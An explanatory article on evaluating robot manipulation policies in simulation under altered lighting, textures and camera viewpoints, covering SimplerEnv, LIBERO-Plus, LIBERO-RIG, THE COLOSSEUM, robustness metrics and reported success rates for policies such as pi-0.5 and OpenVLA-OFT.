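# Testing robot manipulation policies under changed lighting, textures and camera angles: simulated evaluation and SimplerEnv

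## Robot policies, changed scenes and tests in simulation

A robot manipulation policy is a neural network that learns from examples to turn camera images into movements of a robot arm. Such policies can pick up groceries, fold clothes and sort car parts, but a policy that works well on one laboratory table may fail when somebody dims the lights, changes the tablecloth or knocks the camera. Researchers look for these failures by changing the scene and counting how often the robot still succeeds. They do much of this in simulation, where software draws the scene and computes the physics, because trials on real robots are slow and hard to repeat.

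A simulated result is only useful if it at least roughly matches what happens on a real robot. SimplerEnv, a suite of simulated test scenes modelled on real test set-ups, is a well-known attempt to achieve this. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced it, under the name SIMPLER, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024).

### From images to movements

A policy receives one or more camera images several times a second, often with an instruction such as "pick up the can". A scene camera views the workspace from outside, and many robots also carry a wrist camera on the hand. The policy usually outputs seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how to turn it and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot's controller converts these into motor commands, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with new images. An episode is one attempt at a task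 from start to finish, and the success rate is the share of episodes that reach the task's stated goal.

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy network π so that, given a recorded image *o* and instruction *l*, it assigns a high probability to the movement *a* that the person made. It does this by maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *o*, *l*) over all recorded moments.

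That sum measures only how closely the network copies the recordings at each moment, not whether the robot finishes the task. This causes two problems. First, a small error can move the arm to a position that appears in none of the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors accumulate. Second, the network can learn to rely on any feature of the images that makes copying easier, even one unrelated to the task.

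A vision-language-action model (VLA) is first trained on a large collection of images and text, then on robot recordings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes its VLA as converting vision and language into motor control. The earlier training helps the model recognise objects that are rare in robot data and follow instructions worded in different ways, but it contains no information about where a particular robot's camera is.

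The same few policies recur in studies of changed scenes:

| Policy | Origin | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Google, 2022 | An early instruction-following policy, trained on about 130,000 demonstrations from one type of robot |
| RT-1-X | Google DeepMind and partners, 2023 | RT-1's design, retrained on recordings pooled from many laboratories and robot types |
| RT-2-X | Google DeepMind and partners, 2023 | A much larger VLA trained on the pooled recordings |
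| Octo | UC Berkeley, Stanford and others, 2024 | A small open policy trained on about 800,000 of the pooled episodes |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others, 2024 | An open VLA with seven billion parameters |
| pi-0 | Physical Intelligence, 2024 | A VLA that produces a burst of movements at each step |
| pi-0.5 | Physical Intelligence, 2025 | Its successor, trained on a broader mix of data with unfamiliar homes in view |
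| GR00T | NVIDIA, from 2025 | A family of models for humanoids and other robots |

Much of the evidence on simulated testing comes from RT-1, RT-1-X, RT-2-X, Octo and OpenVLA, which are no longer among the most capable policies. The pi models are also older than they seem. Physical Intelligence now offers outside developers access to newer ones (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), but pi-0 is still used for comparison. The evaluation company Playground ranks robot systems by their odds of beating pi-0, and its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the current leader's odds at about 104 to 1. The first GR00T model was a vision-language-action model (VLA). According to *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, it was trained on first-person videos of people, real and simulated robot recordings, and synthetic data. The newest GR00T model has a different design.

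### Why a changed scene can defeat a policy

Suppose that every recording of a robot picking up a mug happens to show the same blue mat. The mat then predicts the right movement about as well as the mug does, and it is bigger and easier to detect. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes this problem by splitting an image into two parts. One, *u*, is what ought to decide the movement, such as the object's shape and position. The other, *v*, merely accompanies it, as a background texture might. An ideal policy satisfies

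P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*),

which means that changing *v* while holding *u* fixed leaves the probability of every movement as it was. A policy that violates this has learned a shortcut. Shortcuts arise when *v* goes along with *u* in the training data and the network finds *v* easier to learn, even if *u* is the better guide. An ordinary test will not expose the fault, because the blue mat is on the test table too.

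In robot data, the accompanying feature can be the camera set-up. Large collections pool recordings from many laboratories, each with its own tables, robots, camera positions and favourite tasks. As *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) explains, a task can become associated with a particular scene or camera arrangement, and the policy may then choose among memorised motions by how the room looks. More data helps only if it adds the missing variation. Another thousand demonstrations on the blue mat would leave the mat as good a cue as before. Removing a camera whose images give the policy a shortcut sometimes helps, but other tasks may need that camera's view.

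Domain shift is the general term for a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it meets in use. New lighting and textures change how objects look. Moving the camera also changes where they appear in the image, and this geometric change alone can make the robot miss, even if the policy doesn't rely on a shortcut.

Take a camera one metre from the table, and let someone turn it by 5 degrees. Every object in view now appears in a direction 5 degrees away from where it appeared before. A policy that has learned a fixed link between positions in the image and places on the table, and does not compensate, will misplace an object by

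1 m × 5 × π/180 ≈ 0.087 m,

or about 8.7 cm. A standard drink can is about 6.6 cm wide, so the gripper would close on the air beside it. From two metres away the same turn would produce twice the error.

A policy can in principle compensate for a turned camera, because the robot's hand usually appears in the same picture and shifts along with the can. A policy that steers by the gap between hand and can should go less wrong than one that steers by the can's position in the frame. A wrist camera also helps, since knocking the scene camera doesn't change its view. Designers cannot easily tell from the training procedure whether a given network has learned to use either clue, which is a good reason to test.

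### Three arrangements of training and testing

"Tested in simulation" can describe quite different experiments, depending on where the policy learned.

Many benchmarks both train and test policies in simulation. This is inexpensive and allows controlled comparisons between methods, but Li and colleagues caution that the policies may behave differently on real hardware. Many tests of VLAs belong in this group even when the original model was trained on data from real robots, because testers often train it further on simulated demonstrations before testing it.

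Other researchers train policies in simulation and test them on a real robot, which they call sim-to-real transfer. The obstacle is the "reality gap", the differences in appearance and physics between the simulated world and the physical one. Earlier work on robots that navigate through buildings also found that policies exploited imperfections in the simulator, which doesn't help them in a real building.

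SimplerEnv does the reverse. It takes policies trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulation, which is called real-to-sim evaluation. The simulator's appearance is therefore itself a domain shift. RT-1's training images came from real cameras, so they already differ from a rendered drink can before the tester changes the lighting. If an episode fails after the tester darkens the scene, the cause may be the darkness, the rendering, or both. A drop in performance in the altered scene therefore means little until the tester knows how the policy performs in the unaltered simulated scene and how that compares with its performance in the real one.

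The obvious reason to accept the complication of simulation is that it saves time and labor. Ten lighting conditions combined with ten camera angles make a hundred scenes. At 50 episodes per scene and one minute per episode, testing a single policy on a real robot would take more than 80 hours, and someone would have to put the objects back after each episode. Simulated episodes can run in parallel and unattended, and Li and colleagues treat testing across many conditions as almost no extra work once the simulator exists.

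Repeatability matters at least as much. A simulator can restore a scene exactly, down to the position of every object, and another laboratory can download the same scene. Physical tests are harder to reproduce. Standard object sets have existed for years, but Li and colleagues point out that lighting, camera set-ups and workspaces have proved hard to standardise. Several robot competitions avoided the problem by bringing everyone to one site, and some projects let distant researchers use a shared robot, but both approaches need long-term upkeep.

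For testing changed scenes, the most relevant advantage of simulation is that the tester can vary one factor at a time, for example by doubling the brightness without changing anything else. Opening a blind in a real room changes the brightness, the colour of the light, the shadows and the reflections all at once.

Simulation still can't replace tests on the real robot. Manipulation is harder to simulate than driving or navigation because the robot constantly touches and moves things, and a slight difference in friction or in an object's centre of mass can decide whether a grasp holds. Li and colleagues regard any simulator as an imperfect proxy. They ask only that if one policy beats another on real robots, it should also win in simulation. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the real success rate, because a simulator could rank policies correctly even if all its success rates were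 wrong.

### Varying the visuals on purpose

Deliberately changing lights and textures began as a training method. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in real images using only simulated ones. They gave the simulated surfaces random, unrealistic textures, reasoning that a network trained on enough variety might treat the real world as one more variation. The network was accurate to 1.5 cm on real images and coped with distracting objects and partly hidden targets. The team then used its output to guide a robot grasping objects in clutter. This combination of a detector and a grasping system was much simpler than a modern policy that maps images directly to movements.

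*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the reasoning in mathematical form. Let *x* be the features that matter, such as an object's position, and *e* those that do not, such as its texture. The simulator draws an image *o*(*x*, *e*), and training minimises the network's average error over random draws of both. If the correct answer does not depend on *e*, this pushes the network towards answers that do not depend on *e* either. For example, the blue of the mat is no longer a useful cue when the mat has a new colour in every image.

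Camera angle fits this scheme less well than texture does. Turning the camera doesn't move the can, so the correct answer stays the same. But the network cannot ignore the turn, because the same spot in the image now corresponds to a different spot on the table. It has to infer the camera's position from the image and correct for it. Randomising the camera during training can teach the network to do this, though it is harder to learn than ignoring a colour.

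Domain randomization varies the scene during training so that the policy learns to handle the changes. Robustness tests vary the same scene settings after training to check whether it did.

### Robot control in late 2026

The newest policies need far less task-specific data than those in SimplerEnv's first experiments. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, but its average success rate was only 40%, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. GR00T 2 is a "world action model". NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* explains that such a policy builds on a model of video, while a VLA builds on a model of images and text, and that the video model gives it a basis for predicting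 how the scene will change.

Google DeepMind is still developing VLAs, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced its most capable one in November. Together with a second model that tracked the overall job, it controlled a humanoid that sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the company disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long they lasted. Without the number of trials, readers can't tell how reliable the 96% figure is, since 100 failures in 2,500 attempts would be much stronger evidence than one failure in 25.

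More surprisingly, general language models, the kind people use for writing and programming, turned out this year to be good at controlling robots. They hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. Three months ago, the top system could do 25% of their tasks reliably, meaning in four out of five attempts or more, and the figure is now 43%. Playground still finds robots slow and most real-robot tasks unsolved. The language models are especially slow. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per inference, compared with about an eighth of a second for the fast version of GR00T 2.

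In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in October 2026, four leading language models all scored lower when the organisers added image noise or blocked part of the lens. All four also trailed a dedicated robot policy on general manipulation. The 华尔街见闻 article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* does not explain the scale of the drops, so their direction is more informative than their size.

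Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a fuller test, published in November. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

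Those totals combine tasks with very different results. Astra had perfect scores on playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor line, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. All the models did badly at loading a dishwasher, with five dishes in the rack after 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Each scored scene had a different room, lighting, layout and props. Because these all changed together, the scores measure how well a model copes with a new scene as a whole and can't be used to isolate the effect of lighting.

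## How lighting, textures and camera angles are varied and scored

A simulated scene starts as a file that lists the objects, their surface materials, the lamps and the cameras. A program called a renderer uses this file to compute the picture each camera would take. To test the effect of a single factor, the tester edits one entry, reruns the same episodes and compares the success rates.

Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which the best open policies succeed in 93% to 98% of episodes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters LIBERO's scenes in seven ways, including by changing the lighting, textures and camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters only the robot's hardware and setup, including its cameras.

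### Lighting

A simple renderer works out how bright a point looks from the angles between the surface, the lamp and the camera. A common textbook formula is

*I* = *L* × [*k*d max(0, **n·l**) + *k*s max(0, **r·v**)^α].

*L* is the lamp's light, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The first term in the brackets is light that the surface scatters evenly. It depends on the surface colour *k*d and the angle between the direction the surface faces, **n**, and the direction to the lamp, **l**. The second term is the highlight, such as the bright spot on a metal pot. It peaks when the mirror direction **r** lines up with the direction to the camera, **v**. *k*s sets the highlight's strength and α sets its sharpness. If something blocks the path to the lamp, the renderer drops that lamp's contribution, which produces a shadow.

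Each lighting test changes part of this calculation. Scaling *L* changes the light's intensity, and changing its red, green and blue parts separately changes its colour. Moving the lamp changes **l**, and the bright sides, highlights and shadows move with it. Fei and colleagues change the lamp's colour, its direction and the strength of the highlights, and switch shadows on or off.

A factor's name doesn't always describe what changed. The light colour factor in *THE COLOSSEUM*, an earlier benchmark (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), applies random red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 to three lamps. Setting all three colour values to 0.05 instead of 0.5 gives white light a tenth as strong, so the factor varies intensity as well as colour.

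Some testers change the lighting by editing the finished image instead of the lamps in the scene. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) start this way in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, adding the same amount to every pixel's brightness and capping the result at the maximum. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the tester adds 0.2, pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, and the difference between them is lost. Shadows stay where they were. The team then tests with edited lamps in the simulator, and finally with real lamps and a real camera.

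A real camera's automatic exposure compensates for changes in room light. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), an 11.5-fold drop in room light changed the average brightness of the front camera's picture by only 3%. Simulators usually have no automatic exposure, so darkening a rendered scene is closer to testing a camera with its exposure locked. Automatic white balance similarly reduces an overall tint. Both adjustments act on the picture as a whole, so neither can remove a shadow or a patch of glare. In a dim room, a longer exposure also blurs anything that moves, and stronger amplification adds grain. Fei and colleagues test image faults separately under the heading of sensor noise, but their five types are motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and distorting glass, which leaves out the grain of a dim picture.

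Simulated light levels are also hard to compare with real ones. *RoboLight* (2026), a dataset recorded on a real robot, gives its two intensity levels as 140 and 1,400 lux, which another laboratory can reproduce with a light meter. A lamp value of 0.5 in a simulator has no fixed physical equivalent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, varies intensity 500-fold, along with colour temperature and a strong directional light that makes the moving robot cast shadows. Without a model of the camera, it is hard to tell what range of real room lighting that covers.

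Rendering quality also affects the unaltered baseline. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) reports that a policy putting an object in a pot succeeded 10% of the time when the renderer left out highlights and 90% when it drew them, apparently because the highlights helped the policy find the pot's hollow. In a test of shadows, the success rate was 12% without shadows, 0% with hard-edged shadows and 49% with soft ones. Switching shadows off therefore doesn't give a neutral scene, and the measured effect of shadows depends on how the simulator draws them.

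### Textures and colours

A plain colour gives every point of a surface the same *k*d. A texture is an image, such as a photograph of wood grain, that the renderer wraps around a shape so that *k*d varies from point to point. Patterns add edges as well as colours, and a network could mistake those edges for the outline of an object, so plain colours and textures are worth testing separately.

Pumacay and colleagues vary colour and texture separately, drawing from 20 plain colours and 213 textures. They also distinguish between the object the robot handles (a wine bottle, say), the object that receives it (the rack), the table and the walls. Their software can't put a new texture on an object built from several shapes, such as a dishwasher, so some combinations are missing and different factors cover different sets of tasks. Fei and colleagues use 950 textures to change the room, for example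 from painted walls to brick, and alter the table or floor separately. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) randomises the texture of the robot arm as well as those of the table, wall and floor, though for training.

Recolouring an object can change the task. If the instruction is "pick up the red cube" and the tester paints the cube blue, a robot that does nothing has arguably behaved correctly. The 2023 paper therefore shifts an object's colour enough to cover the mismatch between simulated and real colours, but not so much that objects of different colours become hard to tell apart.

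Changing a texture in software alters less than changing a real surface. A brick image on a flat wall has no grooves to catch the light. A real tablecloth has folds and may be more slippery than the bare table. A red one also casts a faint red tint on a white mug standing on it. The formula above omits that tint because it counts only light straight from a lamp. Renderers that do more computation also follow light as it bounces between surfaces.

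### Camera angles

In an ideal camera, a point *X* metres to the side of the line of sight and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the picture. The zoom factor *f* is

*f* = (*H*/2) / tan(φ/2),

where *H* is the picture's height in pixels and φ the vertical field of view. Testers can change three things here, and each has a different effect.

Changing the field of view changes *f*, which resizes everything in the image by the same factor. Widening it from 45 to 63 degrees, as Cui and colleagues do at their highest level, shrinks objects to about 68% of their original width. Narrowing it to 27 degrees makes them about 1.7 times as wide and can push some out of the frame.

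Turning the camera in place shifts or rotates the picture but shows the same sides of the same objects. Moving the camera shifts near objects further than distant ones, brings hidden sides into view, and may cause one object to cover another. Cui and colleagues aim the camera back at the workspace after moving it, which separates the effect of the new viewpoint from that of a simple shift of the picture.

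The size of these changes varies widely between benchmarks. Pumacay and colleagues move three outside cameras by up to 0.1 along each axis and turn them by up to 0.05, which is 10 cm and about 3 degrees if the values are in their simulator's standard metres and radians. Fei and colleagues turn the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, double its distance in the extreme case, and move it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. Both call the result a camera perturbation, but a policy that does well on the first could easily fail the second.

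Testers also choose which camera to move. Cui and colleagues test the wrist camera separately from the scene camera, twisting its bracket by up to 15 degrees and sliding it by up to 30 mm. *RoboLab* also moves each camera and finds that the policies it tests are more sensitive to movement of the wrist camera.

The simulated camera is idealized and does not model lens distortion, focus or dirt. A real camera that has been knocked may also be loose and keep moving during the episode, whereas the simulated one stays where the tester put it.

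### Severity and number of changes

In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues set five fixed severity levels for each change, including camera changes.

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera, orientation | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° |
| Scene camera, position (arc around the workspace) | 5° | 10° | 20° | 35° | 50° |
| Scene camera, distance (multiplied or divided by) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
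| Scene camera, field of view (nominally 45°) | ±2° | ±5° | ±8° | ±12° | ±18° |
| Wrist camera, twist and slide | 1°, 2 mm | 2°, 5 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 8°, 20 mm | 15°, 30 mm |

The position and distance rows together describe a single change. To turn the scene camera by *v* degrees, the team tilts, pans and rolls it by *v*/√3 degrees each, because three perpendicular turns of that size combine to roughly *v*. Each turn can go in either direction, which gives eight versions. A list written in advance sets the version for each episode, so every policy is tested on the same scenes.

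Testing at fixed levels of change shows where a policy starts to fail. Drawing changes at random, as in THE COLOSSEUM, samples more of the range but combines mild and severe changes into one score. A score of 50% could come from a policy that fails half the time at every level of change, or from one that handles all the small changes and none of the large ones.

Fei and colleagues also report five levels, but theirs measure difficulty, not physical size. They ran four policies on every altered task and put it in level 1 if all four succeeded, level 2 if three did, and so on up to level 5 if none did. All four policies therefore failed under a level 5 lighting change, but the light did not necessarily change much. The team had also cut 14,000 candidate tasks to 10,030, partly by removing those that all or most of its baseline policies solved. This keeps scores from bunching near 100%, but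 they no longer estimate how often a policy would succeed across all the changes originally generated.

Even levels defined in physical units can't be compared directly across factors. In the table, level 3 is a 10-degree turn in one row and an 8-degree change in field of view in another, and these are not necessarily equally severe. When a benchmark ranks camera position as more damaging than field of view, the ranking therefore holds only for the scales it used. Cui and colleagues add that even their mildest levels are not based on measurements of how far real cameras drift.

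Testers also have to divide a fixed number of episodes between variety and repetition. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus contains 1,599 camera variants, 1,142 lighting variants and 1,076 background variants, and a policy attempts each one once per run. This covers many scenes, but a single failure may be due to chance. Cui and colleagues use far fewer conditions and run 500 episodes of each, with 50 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks.

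Most benchmarks change one factor at a time, but several often change together in a real room, so Pumacay and colleagues also test with every factor switched on, and Fei and colleagues test pairs. If two changes act independently, each should multiply the success rate by its own fraction:

*S*₁₂/*S*₀ = (*S*₁/*S*₀) × (*S*₂/*S*₀),

where *S*₀ is success in the nominal scene, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are success under each change alone, and *S*₁₂ is success under both. Suppose a policy falls from 90% to 72% in dim light and from 90% to 60% with a turned camera. Independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.667 = 48% for the two together, and anything lower means that the changes make each other worse. Fei and colleagues use a covariance that looks more complicated but has the same sign as *S*₁₂*S*₀ − *S*₁*S*₂, so it tests the same thing.

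### Checking that the task is still possible

If the camera turns so far that a needed object, such as a mug, leaves the picture, a failed episode is weak evidence about the policy. Cui and colleagues check for this by replaying a human demonstration under every altered camera and having the renderer label each pixel with the object it belongs to. An object counts as visible in a frame if it covers at least 15 pixels. They flag a camera change as blind for a task if some object needed for the goal is visible in fewer than 5% of the sampled frames. Blind camera changes account for 2,017 of the 40,000 camera episodes run for each policy, or 5%.

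They publish the list of blind episodes but keep them in the score, since the wrist camera may still show the missing object. The check can also rule out a missing object as the cause of a failure. For example, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% on one group of tasks after a large camera move, although no episode in that condition was blind.

This check would need changes before it could be used for lighting. Pixel labels don't depend on brightness, so a mug in total darkness would pass. A lighting test needs to measure whether the object is still distinguishable in the image the policy receives.

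Moving a camera or a lamp doesn't change the physics, so the robot can still do the task. For changes that do affect the physics, such as a shifted robot base, Cui and colleagues scripted a controller to prove that a solution existed. They first planned to exclude any condition in which the controller failed, but dropped the plan after finding that at least one learned policy could solve 29 of the 30 cases the controller could not certify as solvable. Excluding these cases would have removed hard but possible ones and raised the scores, especially those of the less robust policies.

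Perturbations can make a task harder even when it remains possible. Pumacay and colleagues trained a policy on normal scenes, where it succeeded 34.5% of the time, but its success rate fell to 6.4% with all perturbations on. Training on fully perturbed scenes raised that to only 27.5%. The remaining 7-point gap suggests that part of the loss comes from harder tasks rather than unfamiliarity, although the same number of demonstrations also had to cover much more variety.

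### From success rates to a robustness score

*S*₀ is a policy's success rate in the nominal scene, and *S*p is its success rate under a perturbation. For example, suppose two hypothetical policies are tested with the camera turned. Policy A falls from 90% to 60%, and policy B falls from 30% to 5%.

| Score | Formula | Policy A | Policy B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success | *S*p | 60% | 5% | A |
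| Absolute drop | *S*₀ − *S*p | 30 points | 25 points | B |
| Relative drop | (*S*₀ − *S*p)/*S*₀ | 33% | 83% | A |

B looks slightly better by absolute drop, even though it has lost five-sixths of its successes and A only a third. This is a floor effect. Success can't go below zero, so B could lose at most 30 points. If a harsher turn took both policies to zero, A would drop 90 points and B 30, and B would appear three times as robust even though neither worked at all. Floor effects also hide differences between perturbations. If a policy scores close to zero under both a 15-degree and a 25-degree turn, the results can't show how much worse the second is. Cui and colleagues see this at their highest level, where several kinds of change become hard to tell apart.

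The relative drop adjusts for a policy's nominal success rate but is unreliable when that rate is low. A policy that succeeds in 4 of 200 nominal episodes and 2 of 200 perturbed ones has a relative drop of 50%, which could easily be chance. When the nominal rate is zero, the formula divides by zero, and Pumacay and colleagues mark the result as undefined. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to their benchmark, averages changes only over tasks with a nominal success rate of at least 10%. This reduces the noise, but the averages for two policies may then cover different tasks.

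The order of averaging also changes the relative drop. Suppose one task's success rate falls from 80% to 60% and another's from 10% to 0%. The relative drops are 25% and 100%, which average 62.5%. Averaging the success rates first gives a fall from 45% to 30%, a relative drop of 33%.

Some perturbations raise the success rate. For example, Morgan and colleagues found that a larger banana is easier to scoop up. The signed change, *S*p − *S*₀, is positive in such cases, and the absolute change, |*S*p − *S*₀|, discards the direction. If one tablecloth raises success by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, the average signed change is zero, which suggests that tablecloths don't matter, while the average absolute change is 10 points. But absolute changes can't cancel out, so random variation between runs produces a positive average even if the perturbation has no effect. Li and colleagues use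 absolute changes in SimplerEnv's original comparison with real robots.

Cui and colleagues use raw success as their main score and print the nominal rate beside it, accepting that the raw figure mixes general skill with robustness. This is probably best for most purposes, because readers can calculate either drop from the two numbers but can't recover the numbers from a drop alone. They also report a tolerance, the highest level a policy passes before its first failure. Pi-0.5 tolerates a 15-degree turn of the scene camera when the pass mark is 80% success, but only 10 degrees when it is 90% of the policy's own nominal rate.

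Another score compares factors within a single policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) defines the normalised sensitivity to factor *d* as

*I*d = (*S*max − *S*d) / (*S*max − *S*min),

where *S*d is success under that factor, and *S*max and *S*min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across all the factors tested. The least damaging factor scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. A policy with 80% success under new textures, 70% under new lighting and 60% under a new camera angle gets 0, 0.5 and 1. So does a policy with 80%, 79% and 78%, which barely reacts to any of them. The score is therefore useful for checking whether a simulator and a real robot agree on which changes hurt a policy most, but not for judging how robust the policy is.

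## Experiments run wholly in simulation

The simplest way to study changed scenes is to train or fine-tune a policy on simulated demonstrations, then test it in the same simulator with something changed. If only one thing changes, a drop in success must come from that change or from chance, so simulation is a good place to find out which changes hurt a policy and why. These experiments can't show how large the drop would be on a real robot.

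### The first benchmarks

KitchenShift, a 2021 workshop paper by Xing, Gupta and colleagues, was an early study of this kind. It tested imitation-learned policies under several domain shifts in a simulated kitchen.

In THE COLOSSEUM (2024), Pumacay and colleagues tested five policies on 20 tasks. A single type of change typically cut success by 30% to 50%, and all the changes together cut it by at least 75%. Extra objects, a recoloured target and new lighting reduced success the most. In most later studies, camera changes matter more than lighting changes, but this study moved the cameras only slightly. Pumacay and colleagues also made similar changes on a real robot. A straight-line fit between the simulated and real results had an R² of 0.614, meaning that it accounted for about 61% of the variation.

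VLATest (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates test scenes with new lighting, camera positions, object layouts and instructions. Fei and colleagues point out that VLATest and THE COLOSSEUM produce many scenes automatically but don't break each factor down. For example, they don't distinguish a turned camera from one that is further away.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tried to supply that detail with LIBERO-Plus. In their first round of tests, on ten policies, changing the scene camera lowered success rates by an average of 62 percentage points, new lighting by 30 and new background textures by 23. The policies differed widely. New lighting lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 72 points, but lowered that of OpenVLA-OFT, a version with an improved fine-tuning method, by only 11.

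The finished benchmark is now widely used, and newer policies do much better on it. In *MambaAct*, Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pi-0.5 on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and compared it with MambaAct, a variant whose movement-generating part is a tenth of the size. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) quote a higher score for pi-0.5 from another paper and add results for their own design, w²VLA.

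The table gives success rates in percent. The total also includes changes to the robot's starting position, the instruction, and the layout of objects.

| Policy | Nominal | Scene camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 | Fei and colleagues |
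| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| pi-0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 53.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| pi-0.5 | 96.7 | 61.6 | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 78.7 | Pham and colleagues |
| MambaAct | 97.8 | 61.5 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 73.5 | 79.7 | Pham and colleagues |
| pi-0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 84.6 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 69.7 | Tsagkas and colleagues |

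Changing the lighting or background textures now lowers pi-0.5's success rate by only a few points, but changing the scene camera still lowers it by 25 to 35. The biggest improvement from pi-0 to pi-0.5 is in handling unfamiliar starting positions of the arm, a factor the table leaves out. In Pham and colleagues' test, pi-0 succeeds 6% of the time from such positions and pi-0.5 succeeds 71% of the time.

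*ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest total in these recent papers, 87.8% for a world action model, which is 2.1 points above the paper's figure for pi-0.5. The model scored 94.1% with new backgrounds and 96.2% with new starting positions for the arm, but according to the paper, the method alone does not solve viewpoint shifts.

Small leads like this one are hard to interpret. Three papers report totals of 78.7%, 84.6% and 85.7% for Pi-0.5. With 10,030 episodes, chance should move a total by less than one point in either direction, so most of the spread must come from how each team trained or tested the policy. Some teams also run only part of the benchmark. For example, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 tasks, a 15% sample. *RoboSeed* (2026) uses all 10,030 and reports 80.0% for the policy ABot-M0 without training on altered scenes, compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO.

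Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials of each combination. Success under two changes was consistently lower than expected if the changes acted independently. Scores for single changes are therefore likely to overstate how well a policy performs when the light and the camera change together.

### Camera changes in LIBERO-RIG

For LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 episodes with nine policies. For the eight policies that completed the benchmark, average success fell from 93.2% in the nominal condition to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five severity levels. These averages cover eleven kinds of change, including some that leave the image unchanged, such as an arm that moves further than the policy commands.

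Moving the scene camera reduced success the most. At the middle level, which moves the camera 20 degrees around the workspace and changes its distance by a factor of 1.2, average success was 44.8%.

By contrast, adding errors to the arm position reported to the policy did no measurable harm. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97% of the time on one group of tasks even when the reported position was completely wrong. The policies apparently get the arm's position from the camera images, which may help explain why they depend so heavily on the camera.

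The next table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five levels.

| Policy | Nominal | Scene camera turned | Scene camera moved | Field of view changed | Wrist camera shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 96.9 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 67.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| pi-0 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 69.5 |
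| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 | 33.4 | 84.0 |

X-VLA has the best score on standard LIBERO but one of the worst when the camera is moved, so standard LIBERO results are a poor guide to robustness. NORA uses only the scene camera, so shifting the wrist camera has no effect on it, but moving the scene camera nearly always makes it fail.

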